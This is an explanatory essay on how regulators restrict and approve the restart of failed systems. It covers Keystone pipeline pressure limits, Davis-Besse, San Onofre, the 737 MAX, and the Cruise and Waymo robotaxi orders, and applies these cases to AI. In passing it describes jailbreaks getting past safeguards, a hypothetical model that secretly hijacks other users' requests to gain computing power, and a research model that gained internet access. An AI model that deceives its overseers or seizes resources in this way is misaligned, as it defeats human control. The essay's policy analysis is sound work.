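# Regulator-imposed operating restrictions and restart approval after serious AI system failures

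## What an operating restriction and a restart approval are

An operating restriction is a binding limit, short of a permanent ban, on who may run a system, where, how, or at what capability. A restart approval is a regulator's decision that a restricted or stopped system may return to fuller operation. Regulators use both for pipelines, nuclear power and aviation, usually after an accident. They have only recently begun to use them for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and there are few cases so far.

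If a gas pipeline ruptures while running at 1,000 pounds per square inch (psi), the regulator might order the operator to run it at no more than 800 psi until the regulator approves a higher pressure. Gas keeps flowing, though less of it. Engineers call this derating, which means running equipment below its rated capacity for safety. The limit is based on the pressure at the time of the rupture. The parts of the line that did not burst withstood roughly 1,000 psi, a quarter more than the new limit, and that margin allows time to find out what went wrong. The term can also describe an AI system that its developer runs at reduced capability, although it is much less obvious what the equivalent of the 800 psi limit would be.

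### The five parts of an order

Any such order has five parts: the event that triggers it, the quantity it limits, the level it sets, the evidence that would justify restoration, and the body that decides. In the pipeline case, the rupture triggered an order limiting pressure to 800 psi, and the pipeline regulator decides whether to restore pressure based on the findings on the cause and tests of the repaired pipe. An order that sets no level is little more than an instruction to be careful. If an order doesn't specify the evidence needed for restoration, the operator has to guess what would end the restriction, and the regulator can keep it in place indefinitely or lift it as soon as a customer complains.

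For AI, the trigger would be a serious failure, meaning an event in which a system causes or nearly causes grave harm, or in which a safeguard against such harm is found not to work. The definition includes failed safeguards because proof of the failure may well come before anyone is harmed.

More than one body can be involved in deciding whether to stop or restart a system. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework for dealing with AI models that prove dangerous after release, describes how such decisions were made in the Covid-19 vaccine trials. When participants fell ill, the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended that the trial restart, stay stopped, or start slowly with more testing. Regulators could accept the recommendation or ask for more information. AstraZeneca needed the agreement of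 regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the United Kingdom to continue one trial. An AI model sold in many countries could also need approval from several regulators.

The five parts also help to distinguish an operating restriction from similar measures. A fine punishes a breach of the rules, whereas a restriction responds to a hazard, whoever is to blame. According to the Federal Register notice on the US pipeline rules, the regulator may issue a hazardous facility order "in the absence of any violations". The two procedures can also run side by side. When the regulator lifts an order, it may at the same time notify the operator of a probable violation, so a company can be back at full pressure and still face a penalty.

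A permanent ban lacks the fourth part, since no evidence would end it. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires the pipeline regulator to rescind or suspend its order whenever it determines that the facility is no longer hazardous to life, property or the environment. California's Government Operations Agency proposed a similar design for AI on 16 November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials could halt a model immediately on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, would have to use the least restrictive measures that remove the threat, and would rescind the order once the danger had passed. This is only a recommendation, and the state has no such power today.

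Recalls are harder to distinguish from operating restrictions. A car recall brings defective cars back from their owners for repair. An AI model that customers reach over the internet can't be brought back in this way, and people who speak of recalling one generally mean taking it off the market, as witnesses and senators did at the 2023 US Senate hearing that O'Brien and colleagues cite. That is close to an operating restriction that allows no use at all. But a recall typically lets the maker carry out the remedy and resume sales, while a restriction with restart approval keeps the system down until someone other than the maker is satisfied.

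A pre-release licence is not a response to a failure. For example, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) says that China's Interim Measures on generative AI require providers of models that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to register those models and pass a security assessment before release, on criteria ranging from core socialist values to reliability. The assessor has to anticipate what might go wrong, whereas a regulator considering a restart already knows of at least one failure.

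A developer can also impose a pause on itself. According to METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers' safety policies commonly include a commitment to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities appear before the matching protections are ready. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and paused the training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026). This pause had four of the five parts, but OpenAI both chose the evidence for restarting and judged whether it was good enough, an arrangement that restart approval replaces.

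### Terms that an order for AI has to use

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer adjusts during training. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and enough computers can run the model, so a restriction can be enforced only where someone controls the weights. O'Brien and colleagues limit their framework to models that customers use through an interface the developer controls. They exclude open models such as Llama-2, whose weights are widely available, because they consider restrictions on those "largely unenforceable".

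Training produces the model, and deployment puts it to use. Deployment can be public, for customers, or internal, for the company's own staff and research. A regulator used to thinking about products will look first at public deployment and could miss risks in training and internal deployment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company's account of its October restart, notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. The September incident involved such a model, and an order to withdraw a product from customers would not have applied to it.

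An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps with little human input, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The tools come from the harness, the software around the model that also gives it memory and repeated attempts. Because of the harness, a system can become more capable without any change to its weights. *Deployment Corrections* describes an invented scenario in which a company leaves its model unchanged throughout but raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour. Agent software that used to stall a few minutes into each hour suddenly becomes useful and spreads, and some users use it for political destabilisation and the theft of trade secrets. The company restores the hourly cap, exempting pre-approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it some months later, after identifying the culprits and adding tracking.

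A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from causing harm. Refusal training changes the model's weights so that it learns to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a smaller AI system outside the model that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. Jailbreaks are possible partly because safeguards tend to leave the underlying ability in place. For example, O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which people's ratings shape the model's answers, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove the capability.

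A regulator who tests a model only with its safeguards working may underestimate its risk. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of it without the strict biological and cyber safeguards, to a small number of trusted organisations. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 was too great a cyber risk for general release. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* infers that if people can easily jailbreak Fable's safeguards, the public model carries much of the same risk.

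### What a regulator could limit

*Deployment Corrections* gave an early list of the available restrictions, drawing heavily on an appendix by Shevlane and colleagues on safety controls for deployed models. The list has five groups: restrictions on users, limits on frequency of access, restrictions on capabilities or features, restrictions on use cases, and shutdown. The paper is written for developers, who would apply these measures themselves, but a regulator's order could just as well impose most of them. The table shows them alongside seven things that an order for AI might limit, with illustrative levels.

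| What the order limits | What a level might look like | Nearest entry in the 2023 list |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only named and vetted organisations | Blocklists and allowlists |
| Uses | No role in running a power grid | Ban on high-stakes applications |
| Tools and internet access | No web browsing, no calls to outside software | Tool use limits |
| Length of unsupervised work | A person approves each further hour | Autonomy limits, session resets |
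| Computing per task | A fixed budget for each request | None; the list caps prompts and calls over time |
| Number of copies | At most 1,000 running at once | None; the list caps users and applications |
| The model itself | An older or narrower model in its place | "Narrowing" a model, removing capabilities, market removal |

The two gaps are understandable in a list from 2023, when most people used these models as chatbots that answered one prompt at a time. O'Brien and colleagues knew that extra computing at the time of use can make a finished model more capable, but their list includes no cap on that computing.

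Under shutdown, the paper lists a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it, which is close to restart approval. The paper also recommends extensive testing before a model returns, ideally with outside auditors, and "an extremely high bar" where the model has proved capable of catastrophic failure. It acknowledges that some models may never be redeployed. It also advises developers to include an exception for emergencies in their service agreements, which often promise customers a minimum of uptime. Without that exception, a developer will feel pressure to redeploy a model that is still dangerous. A regulator's order would presumably relieve some of that pressure.

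Numerical limits comparable to 800 psi are scarce in this literature. The best example is again hypothetical, from another scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, in which a model secretly hijacks other users' requests to gain computing power. Its developer shuts it down and presses the industry to agree that no existing model with more than 70 per cent of its training compute should have internet access, and that no new model above that threshold should be released, until someone has designed a test for such deceptive behaviour. The scenario has no named decision-maker to judge when such a test is good enough, but it has the other four parts of an order, and the condition for lifting the limit is clear. It includes no reason for setting the threshold at 70 per cent rather than 50 or 90. Stress in a pipe rises in proportion to pressure, but no comparable relationship links a model's tendency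 to deceive to its training compute.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list a year later, and stressed that developers can combine the measures and need thresholds and continuous logging to apply them. Some of the measures have since been used. In June 2026 the US government imposed a limit by user, barring foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic said that it could comply only by suspending the model for everyone. O'Brien and colleagues had already noted that a developer may find it hard to identify people who reach a model through somebody else's application. OpenAI's October restart relied on a limit on internet access. There is also a small precedent for substituting a weaker model, since Anthropic set up Fable 5 to pass certain requests about AI development to a less capable model.

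People already disagree about how broad an operating restriction should be. A bill in the US House, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let officials order a company to shut down a model. Anthropic told the governor of California in October that it opposes a requirement to build switches for entire models and would rather disable the misbehaving agent or cut off the customer involved, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*. The company has a commercial interest in narrow orders. Its position may still be right when one customer is at fault, but it is probably wrong when the fault is in the model's weights, because every copy of the model shares it.

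A wider restriction also causes more disruption for people who depend on the system. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues observe that hardly anyone had come to depend on either. When a model is part of hospital software or an emergency service, a partial restriction may be the only kind a regulator would dare to impose.

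### The questions that remain

To impose operating limits as a pipeline regulator does, an AI regulator needs the legal power to do so, someone who can measure the limit, and a sound basis for lifting it.

The pipeline regulator can cite a specific paragraph in the rules as the source of its power. For AI in the United States, the legal basis is less clear. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* argues that no specific statute binds the executive when it sanctions an AI company, that nobody knows which agency is responsible, and that no threshold defines when a company has failed to meet its commitments. Cato, a libertarian think tank, fears too much government power over AI, but a supporter of strong regulation could make the same complaint, because an order without a clear statute behind it is easier to challenge in court.

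How compliance is checked depends on the limit. An inspector can count running copies or check whether a machine has a route to the internet without assessing the model's capability. An order to keep a model below a given capability level requires a capability test, and the result will depend on the harness, the state of the safeguards and how hard the testers try. It is an empirical question whether two AI laboratories testing the same model would agree as reliably as two engineers reading the same pressure gauge.

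Lifting the limit may well be the hardest of the three. A pipeline operator can replace the cracked section and test the line above its working pressure. O'Brien and colleagues warn that repairing a model may take a good deal of experiment to show that the fault has gone and that the repair has not introduced new ones. When a developer shows that one jailbreak no longer works, the regulator still has to decide how strongly this suggests that the model will resist others.

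## How pipeline, nuclear and aviation regulators restrict and restart

The US pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), restricts failed pipelines often enough to work from something like a standard form. PHMSA's *Corrective Action Order* (2022) for the Keystone oil pipeline mentions "all actions taken by SNG", although the operator was a subsidiary of TC Energy, presumably because the drafter adapted an earlier order and missed the name. Nuclear and aviation regulators have fewer cases, which tend to start from a complete stop and each require a great deal of argument.

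### The pipeline regulator's power

Under section 60112 of title 49 of the United States Code, PHMSA can order corrective action at once and hold a hearing afterwards if it finds that a pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment, and that serious harm is likely. Congress specified in 1994 that corrective action includes "suspended or restricted use of the facility", according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Pipeline facilities hazardous to life and property* (2018). The agency must consider, where relevant, the pipe's age and manufacture, what it carries and at what pressure, and how many people live nearby.

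### Keystone, from December 2022

At 9:01 pm on 7 December 2022, a leak alarm went off on the Keystone pipeline, which carries Canadian crude oil to the United States. The operator shut the line down seven minutes later. A weld near Washington, Kansas, had failed, and 12,937 barrels of oil escaped, some of it into a creek. PHMSA issued its order the next day, before anyone knew the cause, and gave that uncertainty as one of its reasons.

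The order kept a 96-mile segment shut until the agency's regional director authorised a restart. After that, the pressure could not exceed 80 per cent of its level at the failure point just before the rupture. The operator had to reset its alarms, control software and mechanical over-pressure devices to match, so compliance did not depend only on staff monitoring the pressure. It also had to review the pressure data every month and reduce the pressure further if the data warranted it.

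Before restarting, the operator needed the director's approval of a complete restart plan. PHMSA required a daylight restart, with patrols along the line and advance notice to local emergency officials and landowners. The operator had to raise the pressure in steps and hold each step for at least two hours while crews looked for leaks. To return to the old pressure, the operator needed a separate written approval and much more evidence. An outside laboratory acceptable to the director had to examine the failed pipe and send every draft report to him and the company at the same time. An independent party had to take part in the root cause analysis, and the operator had to draw up a plan to look for the same conditions elsewhere on the segment.

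According to Argus Media, the line to Illinois reopened at reduced pressure on 14 December, and PHMSA gave its first approval, for the failed segment's restart plan, just over two weeks after the spill. That segment reopened on 29 December, after 21 days.

Full restoration took far longer. PHMSA's *Amended Corrective Action Order* (March 2023) recorded a pressure of 1,153 psi at the time of failure and kept the failed segment limited to 923 psi. It also extended the pressure restriction to the rest of the two oldest phases of the pipeline, more than 1,200 miles of pipe that had not failed. Since 2007, Keystone had held a special permit to run at 80 per cent of the stress at which its steel is specified to begin deforming permanently. The normal ceiling is 72 per cent, and BNN Bloomberg reports that no other US crude oil pipeline had such a permit. The amended order returned Keystone to 72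 per cent, about 1,296 psi, because the operator's programmes might be "inadequate to address the repetitious pattern of failures". According to ABC News' *Keystone pipeline faces new rules after major oil spill*, TC Energy said it had been running within those limits since the restart. The order therefore probably had little effect on the flow of oil, but the company could no longer choose to run at a higher pressure.

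In early March 2025, 27 months after the first order, PHMSA let the pressure in the failed segment rise to the 72 per cent limit, according to South Bow (2025), the company TC Energy spun off to run the pipeline. The case for safety then rested on the repairs and inspections, because the limit was higher than the pressure at which the weld had broken and left no margin below it.

### The second rupture

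On 8 April 2025, Keystone ruptured again, in North Dakota, spilling about 3,500 barrels from a section that the March approval did not cover. PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026) puts the pressure at the time at 1,252 psi, within the 1,296 psi restriction in force since 2023.

The cause was a crack along a seam weld. It started while the pipe was on its way from the mill, before the line opened in 2010, and grew for 15 years as the pressure rose and fell, until it reached through 79 per cent of the wall. South Bow (2026) called the circumstances unique and pointed out that the pipe met industry standards and had been inspected several times, including with three generations of ultrasonic tools. PHMSA blamed a manufacturing defect too, but also found that the line's operators had no effective programme for managing cracks. They never checked the ultrasonic results with a hydrostatic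 spike test, in which a crew fills the pipe with water and briefly raises the pressure far above normal, so that a dangerous crack fails during the test. Both accounts raise a problem for regulators, because inspection results of the kind that missed this crack are part of the usual evidence for lifting a restriction.

PHMSA issued a new order on 11 April, again with a 20 per cent cut. It covered all sections of the system with similar pipe. PHMSA investigators were at the site every day until the restart, while others interviewed control-room staff in Calgary or watched the laboratory tests in Houston. The line returned to service on 16 April at 1,000 psi, according to the agency's report, although Oil & Gas Journal's *South Bow restarts Keystone pipeline* (2025) cites PHMSA for a restart on 14 April.

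The two orders belong to a longer series. The table gives the spills behind each order and the time PHMSA took to close it.

| Spill | Barrels released | Order issued | Order closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | 400 | 3 June 2011 | 13 January 2015 |
| April 2016 | 400 | 9 April 2016 | 30 March 2017 |
| November 2017 | 6,592 | 28 November 2017 | 29 January 2019 |
| October 2019 | 4,515 | 5 November 2019 | 3 February 2022 |
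| December 2022 | 12,937 | 8 December 2022 | 72 per cent limit still in force in March 2026 |
| April 2025 | About 3,500 | 11 April 2025 | Repair plan awaiting approval in February 2026 |

PHMSA can lift a pressure limit well before it closes an order. Reuters' *U.S. lifts Keystone oil pipeline pressure restrictions* (2018) reported that the agency lifted the limit by letter within about five months of the 2017 spill. PHMSA closed the order nine months after that. It closed each of the first four orders because the operator had completed every required action, but different defects caused further spills. A critic could fairly call this lenient, since each order dealt mainly with the most recent failure and the agency did not restrict the whole line until 2023.

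The restrictions have had a fairly small effect on how much oil the operator ships. Canada Energy Regulator's *Market Snapshot* puts Keystone's average flow in 2025 at 585,000 barrels a day, including a week when the line was shut. That is about 6 per cent below the record of 624,000 set in 2024, when the 72 per cent limit was in force. The penalty for the Kansas spill came separately and much later. *United States of America and the State of Kansas v. South Bow* (2026), a settlement with the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed in July 2026, set it at $26.9 million, with no admission of liability. The settlement also requires an engineering assessment that covers heat stresses before the company removes any pressure restriction.

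PHMSA's orders list the work an operator must do, but leave the director to judge whether the results are good enough. The Canada Energy Regulator has put more of its criteria in writing. In decisions on a pipeline run by TNPI, it required the company to apply at least 45 days before any pressure increase, with evidence that the higher pressure would not harm the pipe's condition within 36 months. It approved an increase for one section near Toronto first and for all the sections later. The 36-month period matters because cracks grow, so a pipe that is sound today may not stay sound.

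### Nuclear power: Davis-Besse and San Onofre

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a plant to shut down under section 2.202 of its rules, and can make the order effective immediately where public health or safety requires it. It often uses a confirmatory action letter instead, which records what the plant's owner has agreed to do. The letter has less legal force than an order, but the NRC would probably issue an order if the owner ignored it. If serious performance problems keep a plant shut, the NRC can also apply Manual Chapter 0350, its procedure for overseeing a restart. A panel of NRC staff takes over from the normal inspection programme, draws up a checklist of what the owner must fix, and advises the senior NRC official who decides whether the plant can restart.

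Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, went through this process after workers found a hole the size of a football in the lid of its reactor vessel in March 2002. Leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the cooling water. The plant was already down for refuelling, and an NRC letter of 13 March committed its owner, FirstEnergy, to keep it down until the agency agreed to a restart. The restart checklist covered not only the lid but also emergency pumps, the plant's system for correcting known faults, and its safety culture, meaning whether staff would raise a problem and managers would act on it. The NRC approved the restart on 8 March 2004 and, with the approval, ordered independent annual assessments for five years.

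Most of the criticism concerned the months before the discovery. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency then accepted FirstEnergy's offer to shut it down in mid-February. The NRC's Inspector General later concluded that the cost to the company had strongly influenced that decision, and that the agency had in effect wanted proof of danger before it would close a plant. Congress's audit office, the GAO, added in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance on when to order a shutdown.

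San Onofre, a nuclear plant in California, is the closer parallel to derating. On 31 January 2012 a tube leaked in one of Unit 3's steam generators, which the owner, Southern California Edison, had replaced a year earlier. Inspectors found unexpected wear in Unit 2 as well. Both units stayed shut under a confirmatory action letter of 27 March. In October, Edison proposed to run Unit 2 at 70 per cent power for five months and then shut it down to inspect the tubes. Its engineers argued that fast, dry steam had made the tubes vibrate against one another, and that at 70 per cent power the steam would be slow and wet enough to prevent the vibration.

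NRC staff asked how this fitted the plant's licence, which required the tubes to remain sound over the full range of normal operation. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that Edison was really asking for a change to the licence, which would entitle the public to a hearing. An NRC licensing board agreed in May 2013. Edison closed both units for good on 7 June, more than 14 months after the letter, saying it could not tell when or whether a restart would come. The NRC never decided whether running at 70 per cent was safe. Supporters of the plant could call the process too slow, though opponents could answer that Edison had wanted to test its theory on a running reactor.

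### Aviation: a grounding and a production cap

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after two crashes within five months killed 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. A grounding sets the permitted level of operation at zero, so the conditions for lifting it are the most relevant part of this case.

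The FAA lifted the order on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, with conditions for the design, the pilots and each aircraft. Boeing had rewritten the software to compare two sensors, act only once per event, and never overpower the pilot. Airlines had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The FAA also would certify each new MAX itself, a job it had previously delegated to Boeing.

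Critics faulted the FAA's timing and rigour. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if left unfixed, yet the agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after China, the European Union and many others had. Relatives of the victims opposed the aircraft's return in 2020 as premature. Other regulators made their own decisions about its return. The European Union cleared the aircraft in January 2021, and Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

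The second restriction on Boeing limited how many aircraft it could build. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for about three weeks while airlines inspected them. On 24 January it told Boeing that it could not expand MAX production, which held the company to 38 aircraft a month. Before any increase, Boeing had to show that its factory was under control, using measures such as hours of rework and shortages of parts. FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines, and on 17 October 2025, nearly 21 months after imposing the limit, the agency allowed the first increase, to 42 a month.

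| Case | Trigger | Limit and level | Evidence for restoration | Who decided | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone, 2022 | Failed weld and oil spill | Pressure: zero, then 80% of pressure at failure | Laboratory tests, root cause, repairs and inspections | PHMSA regional director | 21 days to restart; 27 months to the 72% limit |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | Hole in reactor lid | Reactor power: zero | New lid and a checklist covering equipment and management | NRC | 2 years |
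| San Onofre Unit 2, 2012 | Worn steam generator tubes | Reactor power: zero; owner offered 70% | Cause of the wear and proof that tubes would hold | NRC | Never; closed after 14 months |
| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two fatal crashes | Flights: zero | New software, pilot training, checks on each aircraft | FAA, then other regulators separately | 20 months in the US |
| 737 MAX factory, 2024 | Panel blown out in flight | Production: 38 aircraft a month | Measures of factory quality and FAA inspections | FAA | 21 months to first increase |

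### What makes a reduced level workable

Keystone is the only case in the table where the regulator let the restricted system run with the hazard itself, pressure, at a reduced level. It could do this partly because stress is simple to calculate from pressure, so engineers at PHMSA and the company will get the same answer, while two testers of an AI model may not. The stress around a pipe's wall equals the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the wall's thickness. The pipe that burst in North Dakota was 30 inches across with a wall 0.386 inches thick, so a pressure of 1,296 psi gives a stress of about 50,400 psi. That is 72 per cent of the 70,000 psi at which its grade of steel may begin to yield.

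Even so, the second rupture showed a weakness in the method. The formula describes sound steel, and a crack lowers the pressure a pipe can bear by an amount nobody knows until someone finds and measures the crack. The crack also grew because the pressure kept changing, and a pressure ceiling does not prevent that. The 2026 settlement therefore limits how much pressure and temperature may cycle over a year. A regulator that limits a single quantity has to be fairly sure it has chosen the right one, or be ready to add another.

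Reactor power is as easy to read as pressure, but at San Onofre the link between power and damage came from a computer model of steam flow around thousands of tubes. The manufacturer's model had underestimated the speed of the steam, which let the faulty design through. Edison was therefore asking the NRC to accept a power level justified by better modelling of the same kind. An AI developer that offered to run a system at reduced capability would be in a similar position, since its claim that the lower level was safe would also depend on an argument about what caused the failure.

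The production cap avoided that problem. The FAA limited a number that it could count and that Boeing badly wanted to raise, which gave the company a reason to fix its factory, though nobody claimed that the 39th aircraft in a month was more dangerous than the 38th. For much of the first year Boeing built well under 38 a month, so the cap had little direct effect on output, but the company still had to satisfy the FAA before it could exceed that rate. An AI regulator could similarly cap the number of customers or running copies. Any aircraft built under a cap could still have a bolt missing, so the FAA needed inspections as well.

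All these regulators could also inspect in person. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at operating plants, and the FAA sent more staff to Boeing's factory after the panel blew out. PHMSA staff can watch a company cut out the broken pipe and can accompany the piece to the laboratory. Without that access, a regulator would have to rely on the company's account of the level at which a system was running and of the repair.

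The revenue an operator loses while waiting also affects the outcome. Keystone's operator kept earning money during its 27 months of reduced pressure, and PHMSA had time to review the evidence. San Onofre earned nothing while it was shut, and its owner gave up on restarting it before the NRC had finished its review.

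## Driverless cars and chatbots restricted by regulators, 2023 to 2026

Robotaxis (self-driving taxis) have come under restrictions more like those on pipelines and aircraft than any other AI product has. A company usually needs a permit to run them on public roads, so a regulator already knows the company and can narrow or suspend its permit. Most countries do not require a permit for a chatbot, and the authorities that restricted chatbots relied on laws about personal data and illegal content.

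### Cruise, 2023

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, to carry paying passengers in San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a driverless Cruise car entered an intersection on a green light and collided with an emergency vehicle, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The day after the crash, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The DMV and the commission have "overlapping jurisdiction" over driverless cars, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

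Cruise agreed to halve its fleet, running no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The limit was to last until the DMV finished its investigation and Cruise took "appropriate corrective actions", according to Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*. Cruise could in principle have refused, but Carscoops reported that the DMV had reserved the right to suspend or revoke its permits. The DMV did not publicly explain why it chose half as the size of the cut or define a sufficient correction.

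The fleet cut lasted less than ten weeks. On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a woman in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the robotaxi then pulled to the kerb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, citing safety and the company's failure to disclose full details of the collision, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*.

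The DMV said that the video Cruise first showed it ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown the whole recording. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not pointed out the dragging.

California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four provisions of state rules under which the department found that the cars were not safe for the public, that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, that its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and that safety required an immediate suspension. The suspension had no set length. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps for reinstatement, which the statement does not reproduce, and would approve an application only when Cruise had completed them "to the department's satisfaction". Cruise could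 still gather evidence on California roads because it kept its permit to test with a safety driver, who sits in the car and can take over.

The finding of misrepresentation probably made a restart harder, because a software update could not show that Cruise would be candid after the next accident. In November 2023 the company recalled 950 cars to install an update that would stop them from pulling over after such a collision. It had by then suspended its driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned the same month. In 2024 Cruise resumed driving in several cities with people at the wheel.

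Cruise never got its permits back, because GM stopped funding the robotaxi business on 10 December 2024, more than 13 months into the suspension. GM cited the time and money it would need to expand, and growing competition. A paper from the California Assembly Transportation Committee, with figures up to November 2025, still listed Cruise as having lost its deployment and driverless testing permits. The suspension clearly hurt the business, but GM had already spent more than $10 billion on Cruise and might have given up anyway. As at San Onofre, the owner closed the operation before the regulator had approved a restart.

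### California's rules since April 2026

In 2023 the California DMV got the fleet cut by requesting it. On 28 April 2026, after a year of drafting and public comment, California approved new rules that let the department order one. The final text, the DMV's *Order to Adopt*, lists four kinds of restriction on a deployment permit: reducing the number of cars running each day in an area, narrowing the operational design domain (the conditions the system is designed to drive in), shortening the hours of operation, and requiring a test driver or support staff in the car.

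The text of the California DMV's new rules gives area, road type and weather as examples of the operational design domain. The list omits speed but is open-ended. The DMV's announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), includes speed limits among the new powers. An earlier version of the state's driverless rules, the DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text*, also included speed in the domain. The DMV can therefore limit fleet size, speed, area and the weather in which vehicles may drive.

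The DMV must normally give 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, but it can act at once if it determines that the cars pose an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV conducts the hearing itself, through its director or one of its own officers.

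To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the deficiencies that led to it. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no test or minimum mileage, so the DMV can ask for whatever fits the failure. By contrast, a company that wants to add a new type of road to its permit must first drive at least 25,000 test miles (more for heavy trucks, fewer for low-speed vehicles) across the intended conditions. Having no fixed mileage for lifting restrictions may be sensible, since a car could drive 25,000 miles and meet very few closed lanes.

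The DMV's freedom to decide also makes it dependent on what a company chooses to submit. A company applying for a permit must describe its safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use. In its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the DMV explained that it asks how the evidence supports the argument but does not require all the evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous. It also acknowledged that no single safety standard covers automated driving. By contrast, a pipeline regulator that receives every draft laboratory report at the same time as the operator can examine a repair more closely.

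Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The company must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent, and the DMV can then request video, sensor data and the software version. Local emergency officials also gained the power to close an area by electronic message and decide how long the closure lasts. Each company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

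### Waymo, November 2026

The California DMV restricted Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, on 11 November 2026. Waymo had carried passengers on California freeways for only a year. In April and May its software repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones in California and Arizona. One passenger told CBS News that his car sped up at a construction zone with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

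Waymo stopped freeway rides in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June to update their software, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars entered a closed stretch of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

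The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). It bars driverless operation on every California freeway but still allows it on ordinary streets. Waymo said it would continue freeway tests with specialists at the wheel. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that those tests will take place outside California, although an order limited to driverless permits would seem to allow them in the state too.

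To resume freeway service, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. The order has no end date. It describes evidence specific to the failure, which is more than the public could learn about the steps required of Cruise. But it does not specify how many simulated or real closures the cars would have to handle, or how many mistakes the DMV would accept.

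Waymo stressed that the Route 101 incident involved no injury or collision. It also claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that its crash rate per mile is falling. These figures are relevant to whether Waymo should operate at all, but they are weak evidence about its safety in work zones, which make up a tiny share of the miles driven and put people on foot close to fast traffic. A company can have a good average while repeating one dangerous mistake, and the DMV cited "recurring incursions".

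A fair objection to the order is that it may endanger some passengers. If Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, passengers who switch to an ordinary taxi for a long trip face a higher risk. To compare that risk with the danger to road workers, the DMV would need separate crash rates for freeways and ordinary streets.

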